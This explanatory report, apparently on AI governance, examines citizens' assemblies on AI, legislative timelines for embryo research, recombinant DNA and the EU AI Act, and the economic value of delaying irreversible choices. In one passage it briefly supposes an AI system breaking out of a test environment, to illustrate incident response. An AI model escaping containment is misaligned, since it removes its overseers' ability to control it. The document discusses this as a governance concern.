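Meta sponsored the discussions but let Stanford run them, an outside committee checked the briefing, and the lab published results that were not all flattering to chatbots. Meta probably had the most influence over what was left off the agenda. A company is unlikely to fund a weekend on whether it should stop building its main product, and a campaign group that funded one would be suspected of the opposite bias. People might find universities more credible. In the Swiss survey, 57 per cent had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

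### Pressure within groups

People may also give way to a confident speaker or to the majority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to become more extreme. A review of 80 studies of deliberation, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that about half reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease.

Deliberative polls have some protection against pressure to conform. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so a group is unlikely to consist only of enthusiasts. Each person then fills in a questionnaire without having to agree with anyone. If this pressure were the main reason people changed their minds, opinions should nearly always move closer together, but in the virtual-worlds forum they often moved apart.

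This kind of influence is still possible. In the college discussions, even people who said nothing about a proposal moved towards whatever the speakers in their group supported. They may have found the arguments convincing or gone along with the group, and transcripts cannot show which.

Assemblies are more exposed to pressure to agree, because members have to approve a text together. The Belgian panel passed its messages almost unanimously after members had explained their reasons to everyone. One man agreed with the final message but abstained because he felt he had been able to take little part in the debate. Two others doubted that the panel knew enough to take a position on the economy. The report includes their objections, which show that the agreement was less complete than the vote suggests.

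## How a small assembly's judgement could reach the public and the law

The advice that 60 Belgians gave the EU on AI in 2024 was not binding, and neither was the advice of the Swiss assembly or the Irish jury. Political scientists call such a group, chosen by lot to mirror a population, a *mini-public*. Its judgement can authorize something only if an accountable body or the voters adopt it.

### Routes to a binding decision

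Most mini-publics send recommendations to a parliament or a government, which may accept, change or ignore them. A government can also put a mini-public's proposal to a referendum. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen voters spends several days studying a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

Other routes avoid both parliaments and referendums. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, credits an online consultation called vTaiwan with half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules on Uber, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Hélène Landemore's book *Democratic Reason* defends the judgement of large and varied groups. She and John Tasioulas have proposed that a worldwide citizens' assembly join or replace OpenAI's appointed board (Democracy Without Borders), though such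 an assembly would bind only that company.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. The council would influence how models behave but not how quickly companies build them.

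### Ireland's referendum on abortion

The best-known mini-publics to have affected national law are Ireland's assembly on abortion and France's convention on climate.

| Step | Ireland: abortion | France: climate |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | October 2016 | October 2019 |
| Final votes | April 2017 | June 2020 |
| Next political step | Parliamentary committee reports, December 2017 | Government presents a bill, February 2021 |
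| Referendum | May 2018 | Promised, then abandoned in July 2021 |
| Law | December 2018 | August 2021 |
| First meeting to law | 26 months | 22 months |

Since 1983 Ireland's constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which in almost all cases prevented parliament from allowing abortion. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. They spent five weekends on abortion and heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. In the final votes, 87 per cent opposed keeping the clause as it was, and 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful whatever the woman's reason, though most of these wanted a time limit.

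A parliamentary committee then spent the autumn on the assembly's report and recommended abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government published an outline of the law before the referendum, so voters knew what parliament intended to pass. On 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted to remove the clause.

The assembly probably changed few votes directly. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly seems to have had more influence on politicians, who learned that ordinary people would support a more liberal law after hearing the evidence. An assembly on AI might similarly do more to persuade nervous legislators than to educate the public.

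Irish voters do not always agree with an assembly. In March 2024 they heavily rejected two constitutional changes that came from an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the proposed wording.

### France's convention on climate

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's convention in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that began over fuel taxes. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them by regulation.

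The members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three within days: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government and parliament weakened many others.

- Members wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours.
- They wanted to tax cars weighing more than 1,400 kg. The government started the tax at 1,800 kg.
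- They asked for a crime of "ecocide", and parliament created a lesser offence.
- They wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution. Both houses had to agree on the wording first, and the Senate would not accept that France "guarantees" it.

The convention also asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until the government had assessed their effects on health and the climate. In September 2020 Macron mocked opponents of 5G by saying that he did not believe in the "Amish model", and the state began auctioning the frequencies two weeks later. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

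Ireland's assembly dealt with one main question, while the French convention's package of 149 measures gave every affected industry something to oppose. In addition, Ireland's constitution could be changed only by referendum, so politicians could not quietly drop the matter once they had accepted the need for change. An AI assembly would therefore do better with a narrow question, such as whether to allow training above a set threshold, and a date for a vote on the answer.

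Both assemblies were also slow. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks deliberation may "slow things down just enough" for decisions to become legitimate. This delay works when nothing changes before the decision. Ireland's ban stayed in force while the assembly met, but AI companies would keep building during a deliberation unless a law or an agreement stopped them.

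### Whether outsiders change their minds

A voter who has never studied AI could treat an assembly's conclusion as evidence of what she would think if she studied it. Suppose she has no idea which side she would end up on, and 70 of 100 people like her support a ban after hearing the evidence. Her best estimate is then about a 70 per cent chance that she would support it too. Learning the result takes a minute instead of 20 hours of study. It helps only if she believes the members resembled her and the organisers were fair.

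Sean Ingham and Ines Levin (2018) tested this idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Influence Public Opinion?* In their survey experiment, people who learned a mini-public's conclusions moved closer to its members' opinions. The result supports the theory, though people in a real campaign, unlike those in the survey, may never read the conclusions.

Jane Suiter and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment before Ireland's 2018 referendum on removing the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. People who read about the mini-public and its findings knew more about the issue, and people who read arguments for and against the change felt more empathy for the other side. Empathy could help in a dispute over AI, where each side tends to think the other foolish or corrupt.

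The best evidence from a real election comes from Oregon, where a panel in 2010 voted 21 to 3 against a measure to impose longer minimum sentences on some repeat offenders. John Gastil and colleagues (2018) found in an online experiment that reading the panel's statement changed voters' knowledge of the issue and how they intended to vote. The measure still passed with about 57 per cent of the vote. Many voters never read the statement, and some who did may have supported the measure anyway. An assembly on AI would have the same trouble reaching people, and would also have to compete with advertising from wealthy super PACs.

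### Deferring to people one did not choose

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens have no good reason to defer to a mini-public. They did not choose its members and cannot remove them. The members may have resembled the public at the start, but they changed their minds during the sessions, and the public did not go through the same reasoning.

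Lafont's objection also applies to the voter who learned that 70 of 100 people supported a ban. The voter might belong with the other 30, and if she has firm religious or political views, she may be fairly sure that she does. Lafont accepts mini-publics that start a public debate or challenge a decision, but not ones that decide in the public's place. On her view, Ireland's assembly was acceptable because voters had the final say after a campaign, but an assembly with the power to permit superintelligence would not be.

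Organisers can narrow the gap between members and outsiders a little. Euiyoung Kim of Seoul National University ran an assembly on climate policy with 50 residents of a Seoul district, and his team built a website where other citizens could submit opinions. AI sorted and summarised these for the members, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's workshop report *‘Supercooperation’*. But outsiders still could not vote on the result.

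The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a broader complaint about Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, arguing that its proposal to do without elected politicians would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". Her plan for AI is less radical, because it leaves governments in place and asks them to act on what citizens say.

### What an assembly should decide

Assemblies also handle some tasks better than others. A blog post of August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, distinguishes four.

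- Stating values, such as how much risk a society will accept and for what purpose. Assemblies do this well.
- Diagnosing a technical incident. Assemblies do this badly, because it needs speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share.
- Choosing an emergency response. An assembly would be too slow during the emergency, but could set limits beforehand on what officials may do.
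- Reviewing afterwards whether officials and institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies suit this too.

If an AI system broke out of a test environment, the response should not wait for an assembly of 100 citizens to meet. But the assembly could decide in advance what kind of incident should stop development and who would have to approve restarting it. In practice, whoever diagnoses an incident also has a lot of influence over whether it counts as one that should stop development.

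### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

Ireland has more experience of citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, but it does not appear to have agreed to hold one on AI. A parliamentary committee called for one in December 2025, among 85 recommendations listed in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). When the committee repeated the call in June 2026, its vice-chair, James Geoghegan, said assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" on other issues (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

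The government has followed other advice, setting up the national AI Office that the committee wanted, as The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026) reported in August. In October the prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair (The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026)). He also promised a forum with trade unions and other interested groups, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). Such a forum is quicker to set up than an assembly drawn by lot, but its members speak for their organisations.

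On 3 November Geoghegan was still proposing a citizens' assembly (*Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, The Irish Times, 2026). His party is in the governing coalition, so opposition from outside government cannot be the only obstacle to one.

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have reached far more people than any citizens' assembly. Landemore describes several of their efforts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic trained a research model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it gave less biased answers in some areas than the standard model. In one week of 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

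In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts. The company had already shown that it could consult the public cheaply, but it did not do so for the document that mattered most.

In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported. OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, to survey about 1,000 Americans. Tang's impression was that people disliked the idea of OpenAI adjusting its models for everyone without explanation (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs).

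Like Meta's forums, none of these exercises seems to have asked whether the company should slow down.

### Landemore's plan in three tiers

Landemore would prefer a global process held in person, with assemblies in as many countries as possible and a worldwide assembly at the end. She, Andrew Sorota and Tang called for one in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). She now fears there may not be enough time for a process that takes a few years, so her August 2026 plan starts with something faster.

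1. Within months, the largest AI companies would ask their users, through their chatbots, what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI, with separate results for each region so that real disagreements stayed visible.
2. People around the world would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI moderating. They could correct or replace its recommendations and the reasons that the models had given for them.
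3. Over several years, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

If time ran out after the first tier, the world would still have a draft. Slower development would give the later tiers time to replace that draft. A two-year slowdown would therefore be valuable to Landemore even if it did nothing for safety, because she would depend less on the first tier, which she trusts least.

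The chatbots would reach a huge number of people. OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta each reported around that number. But many people use more than one chatbot, so these figures overlap, and a billion is only about an eighth of humanity. The chatbots would miss people without internet access and, unless Chinese companies joined in, most people in China, where these three companies do not officially offer them.

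Landemore admits that the users may not represent the world, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. This is a fair defence of a draft that people can revise, but it would be a poor defence of using the draft to permit superintelligence, because the people left out might have no chance to correct that decision.

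Landemore also concedes that the models would not be neutral. The Economist compared the values of 25 models with those of people surveyed in 88 countries, and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests having several models debate the draft, to leave a record of their disagreements. That would help less if the models shared a bias, as the six that Hewitt and colleagues tested may.

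A few companies would control the whole first tier, including the questions, and they have an obvious interest in the answers. Outside bodies may not be ready to check them. Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in May 2026 that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation (Weinberg, 2026). Studies of online participation platforms under President Obama and in Singapore suggest that these platforms can attract people without giving them real influence (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*).

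The final constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners cite. She hopes that countries refusing to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. But the declaration took decades to gain its authority. Her plan could produce a text in months, though the text would take much longer to gain authority.

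### A global assembly as a trusted witness

Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that companies and governments are in a *stag hunt*, a problem in game theory named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the rest go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

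A small gain in trust between companies can change whether they slow down. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 40 per cent. With five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to slow down, that chance is 59 per cent. If each is only 80 per cent likely, it falls to 33 per cent, and the company should race.

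Landemore and Tang say that trust requires a way to verify that everyone has slowed down and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But because the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, the evaluators could not reassure a rival company, still less a rival government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

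The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 15, a company would race even if it were certain the others would slow down, and no witness could help. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which is how the race looks to anyone who thinks the first country with superintelligence would dominate the rest. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. This will convince those who agree about the danger, but the leaders who most need reassurance may not agree.

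An assembly of ordinary people also could not tell on its own whether a company was secretly training a larger model. It would have to rely on technical inspectors, and could at best vouch that the inspectors had been open and had answered its questions. It would be hard to make the assembly independent of governments. The Chinese government, for instance, could decide whether its citizens were free to attend and what happened to them afterwards.

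### Plans for a global assembly

A permanent global citizens' assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to two of its organisers, Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* It was due to start with climate change and turn to AI in early 2026. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign the assembly supports, was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies on AI.

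A global assembly would also need someone to receive its recommendations. The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in November 2026, but it did not aim to negotiate formal rules, according to Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. At the summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Ireland and France took about twice that long to get from an assembly's first meeting to a law.

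## How long legislatures have taken over new technologies

Ireland had argued about abortion, and France about climate change, for years before their citizens' assemblies met. When a technology is new, legislators also have to find out what it does, and most have needed far more than two years. The dates are well known for Britain's laws on embryos, America's first rules for genetic engineering and the European Union's AI Act, and they show which stages took the most time.

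### Embryo research

Louise Brown's birth in July 1978 showed that doctors could create a human embryo in a laboratory. British attitudes to IVF were favourable at first but became more critical, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Doctors had embryos left over from treatment, and Parliament had not decided whether scientists could experiment on them.

An American advisory board reported within a year, in 1979. It cautiously supported embryo research, provided that nobody kept an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days (*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*). In 1982 the British government appointed its own committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended the same limit in 1984.

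Warnock's committee declined to say when human life begins because, according to *The beginning of becoming a human*, it thought the question mixed fact with moral judgement and had no single answer. It asked instead up to what stage of development scientists could justifiably destroy an embryo. At about 15 days an embryo forms the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, and after that it can no longer split into twins. Inspectors could enforce a 14-day limit by counting the days. The limit also barely restricted researchers, who could not yet keep embryos alive that long.

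In February 1985 British MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, and it failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Over the next five years, scientists campaigned for their work and showed that it could help couples avoid passing on inherited diseases. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, passed that year, made it a crime to keep an embryo longer and set up an authority to license each project.

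The embryo research case is good evidence that extra time can change a legislature's decision. It is less clear that MPs changed their minds because they understood more. The scientists were well organised by 1990, and an opponent of the research could fairly say that the delay had given a lobby time to win.

The settlement has lasted. Almost every country that specifically permits embryo research uses a version of the 14-day rule, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan applied to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, which did not exist when Parliament voted. The licensing authority could still consider her application under the 1990 Act, as *Emerging ethical perspectives* describes. Pressure to change the 14-day limit grew only after scientists learned to keep embryos alive in the lab for nearly two weeks.

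### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause incurable disease. To avoid passing them on, doctors can move the parents' main DNA into another woman's egg that has healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. This is usually called mitochondrial donation, but *Sharpening the cutting edge* calls the name a mistake because doctors transfer the parents' DNA rather than the mitochondria.

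*Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) gives the dates. Newcastle University applied for a research licence in May 2004 and received it in September 2005. In 2008, after nearly two years of debate, Parliament revised the 1990 Act and gave itself the power to permit treatment later by a simple vote on regulations. In November 2010 the government received a request to use that power, and four years of inquiry followed.

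- A scientific panel reported in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the technique was unsafe.
- The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, ran its own consultation and supported treatment in June 2012.
- The licensing authority consulted the public and reported general support in March 2013.
- The government published draft regulations in February 2014 and consulted again.

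The Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 on 3 February 2015, and the Lords by 280 to 48 three weeks later. The Commons vote came nine years and five months after the research licence.

Critics said Parliament had rushed, but Craven and colleagues reply that the debate had lasted 17 years, counting from an official report in 1998. Most of them belonged to the Newcastle team that hoped to offer the treatment, so they had a stake in the answer, but the dates support their claim. Even a long debate can leave people out, and *Rendered invisible?*, which reviews the main British documents, calls the women who would provide the eggs an "absent presence" in them.

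Doctors could not legally offer the treatment until Parliament voted, but researchers could keep experimenting in the laboratory. Evidence therefore accumulated during the delay, and the decision remained Parliament's, though the delay did hurt families who wanted the treatment.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses could infect people. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg in April 1974.

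That July, Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. *Trust in Science* lists two kinds. One would create self-copying DNA with genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Laboratories generally complied.

The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants partly lifted the halt and agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In June 1976, 23 months after the halt began, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based largely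 on the conference discussions.

The scientists at Asilomar were quick partly because they left out the largest question, whether the research should proceed, and dealt only with the conditions for it. Some scientists who were absent disagreed with this approach, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, took up the question of whether it should proceed in the summer of 1976, after people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had done so.

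The Cambridge city council paused the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for a few months and appointed a review board of eight residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board heard scientists on both sides and reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council passed a law based on the board's recommendations in February. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres for biotechnology companies, so the pause and review did not drive the industry away.

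Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. The NIH guidelines were binding only on federally funded scientists, and the NIH relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

The dispute also led biologists to mostly stop suggesting future experiments in public, according to *Tinkering with genes and embryos*. They discussed such ideas instead in lectures and review articles for other specialists. If AI companies reacted the same way to the threat of a moratorium, the public would have less information to deliberate with.

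### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission appointed an expert group on AI in 2018 and proposed a law in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do thousands of things its makers had never listed. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, and most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

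The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being late in setting up national authorities, which had left companies facing costs without knowing how to comply. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU took 39 months to pass the act and less than eight to postpone part of it.

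The regulation also bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, citing developments in technology and society since 2024. The EU had to update its list of prohibited uses within two years. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, the EU did not postpone the older bans or the duties on general-purpose models. The rules most relevant to frontier AI therefore stayed on schedule.

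The first high-risk duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, and AI has already changed a great deal in that time. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models had taken only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### From alarm to law

Some of the starting dates below are a matter of judgement. AI had no single event like Louise Brown's birth, so its row starts with the expert group. The mitochondrial row starts with the first research licence.

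| Case | Start | Inquiry | Report | Law or rules | Start to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research, Britain | 1978 | 1982 | 1984 | 1990 | 12 years |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | September 2005 | February 2011 | June 2014 | February 2015 | 9 years 5 months |
| AI Act, EU | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | August 2024 | 6 years |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1973 | April 1974 | February 1975 | June 1976 (guidelines only) | 3 years |
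| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | June 1976 | August 1976 | January 1977 | February 1977 | 8 months |

Only the Cambridge decision was quick enough to fit within the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. If the length of computer-security tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than 200-fold while a frontier AI law went from proposal to coming into force, assuming the law took as long as the EU's did.

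But much of that time was not spent on inquiry or drafting. Warnock's committee worked for two of the 12 years. Britain waited four years before appointing it, and six more passed between its report and the act. The final stages can also be quick. The British government decided to draft its mitochondrial regulations in June 2013, and Parliament approved them 20 months later. An extra year or two would therefore help a legislature that already had a report and a bill much more than one that had not yet appointed a committee.

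Amodei does not expect legislators to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that "passing laws can take time", so companies should set standards together in the meantime. His November essay asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days, and has put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. The Tech Trenches post complains that nobody outside the company can check either promise.

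A 90-day wait would give inspectors time to test a model, but the quickest public decision in the table took about eight months. If four successive generations of models each waited 90 days, the delay would total about a year, though companies would probably arrange their work to lose less time.

### Two theories of why control comes late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". A young technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they do, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this partly to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

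The legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that technologies develop faster and faster while the law, if anything, is slowing down, because legislatures deadlock and regulators and courts take years. This *pacing problem*, as he calls it, leaves some products under obsolete rules and others under none.

Slowing the technology would solve the pacing problem as well as speeding up the law would. Suppose a law takes six years and a dangerous capability is three years away. The gap would close if developers worked at half speed or legislators worked twice as fast. It would also close if developers took two extra years and legislators finished one year sooner. Marchant himself wants new legal tools that work faster than ordinary legislation.

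Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to slow the technology rather than speed up the legislature. A legislature that works faster has to decide with less knowledge, and may write rules for the wrong thing, as the EU might have done if it had passed its 2021 proposal unchanged before ChatGPT appeared. But people have to learn about the technology's effects during the slowdown for it to help, and they learn many of those effects by using the technology. The best slowdown for learning would hold back new models while people kept using and studying the existing ones.

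A slowdown that delays only new models would still let companies sign up customers and raise money on existing ones, and more workers and investors would come to depend on them. Legislators could end up knowing more about AI but having less freedom to act on what they know. They can avoid this by deciding something early, even if only who may lift the slowdown and on what evidence.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover early and correct easily. He called this quality corrigibility, a word AI researchers now apply to their own systems. The early rules on recombinant DNA fit this advice because they were strict and easy to relax. The advice also counts against building a system that nobody could switch off, even if legislators had plenty of time to study the question first.

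### What made decisions quick or lasting

The quickest decisions answered narrow questions. Cambridge's board had to decide whether certain experiments could take place in the city, and the Asilomar scientists had to decide which precautions each experiment needed. The AI Act covered uses ranging from toys to job applications. It required long negotiations, then technical standards that were not ready in time.

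Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research was narrow and durable, and a limit on the computing power used to train a model looks like the nearest equivalent for AI. It would also be easy to measure, but it would probably not last as long. A 15-day-old human embryo is much the same as it was in 1984, whereas developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power. A legislature would therefore have to let a regulator adjust the limit.

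British legislators did something similar for embryos. The 1990 Act set the principle and left each application to a permanent authority, which is why the Act could deal with CRISPR. Parliament returned to the subject in 2001 and 2008 as the science changed. Warnock's committee had a clear mandate from the government and so could make specific recommendations. It could not make the government act on them, though, and the government took three years to publish firm proposals.

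Temporary halts helped in 1974 and 1976 because they were small. Berg's letter covered two kinds of experiment in a new field, whose scientists mostly knew one another and depended on public money. It also proposed a conference within months to reconsider the halt. Scientists who disliked Cambridge's halt could work in another city. A halt to frontier AI training would put hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and companies would have much stronger reasons to break it or to move.

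Setting a date to reconsider a law works only if someone has to prepare for it. Switzerland's parliament has extended its moratorium on GM crops five times without settling whether to allow them. The EU gave itself two years to prepare for its duties on high-risk AI systems, then postponed them when its preparations fell behind.

### Laws passed in a hurry

Passing a law quickly does little harm when the law is narrow. On 15 November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by cloning. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2002, so the emergency law was less necessary than MPs had thought, but it stopped no useful research. Parliament replaced it with a broader ban in 2008.

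Broad laws passed under pressure have done worse. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU required phone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications. The directive took about six months from proposal to adoption. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down because it intruded on the privacy of nearly everyone in Europe without adequate limits. The British government feared losing the records, and Parliament passed a replacement that July, three days after ministers introduced it. A year later the High Court ruled that part of the replacement was unlawful too.

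The British law did have two useful provisions, an expiry date at the end of 2016 and a requirement that an independent reviewer examine the powers well before then. The reviewer reported in June 2015, committees of both Houses examined a draft of the next law, and Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016, 28 months after the emergency law. In 2018 the High Court ruled that part of this act was also unlawful, and the government had to amend it.

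## When waiting for public judgement is worth the cost

The EU took six years over its AI Act, and Britain took 12 years over embryo research. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn and what they lose by waiting. Economists have a simple way to compare the two when a choice is irreversible.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could never restore once it had built on it. They showed that a government that expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to build than one that ignores what it might learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if decision-makers are uncertain, cannot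 undo the choice and can learn something by waiting.

Suppose an attempt to build superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 100, failure is worth −300 and never building is worth 0. Building now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so a government that had to choose today should build.

If the government waits and learns whether building would succeed, it will build only if the answer is yes, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it learns nothing, it will build anyway, with an expected value of 20. With an even chance of learning the answer, waiting is worth 50 before subtracting the losses from delay.

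| Chance that waiting reveals the answer | Value of waiting, before its cost | Waiting pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 80 | 60 |
| One in two | 50 | 30 |
| One in ten | 26 | 6 |
| None | 20 | 0 |

The gain from waiting is 60 times the chance of learning the answer, because the answer would prevent an expected loss of 60 from failure (0.2 × 300). If the government could repair a failure for 50, building now would be worth 70, and waiting could add at most 10.

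The result also depends on the chance of success. If that chance is below 75 per cent, building now does more harm than good on average, and the government should refuse unless it learns something reassuring. Two people who put the chance at 70 and 80 per cent will therefore disagree about whether building or waiting needs to be justified, even if they agree on everything else.

### Learning, cost and legitimacy

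If the loss from delay is between 6 and 30, someone who expects a legislature to learn the answer half the time will favor waiting, while someone who expects it to do so one time in ten will not.

Public deliberation can reveal how much people mind the possible outcomes, though it is unlikely to reveal whether a system is safe. Suppose the government thinks its citizens, after deliberating, are equally likely to put the harm from failure at 100 or at 500. The average is still 300, so building now still looks worth 20. Building is worth 60 if they settle on 100 but −20 if they settle on 500, in which case the government should refuse, which is worth 0. Waiting for their judgement is therefore worth 30 on average, 10 more than building now, and the gain comes entirely from learning what citizens value.

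If delay costs 2 a month, an even chance of learning the answer justifies waiting up to 15 months, while a one-in-ten chance justifies only three. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took eight months to decide on a few kinds of genetic experiment. At that rate, an extra month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of learning the answer by more than one in 30.

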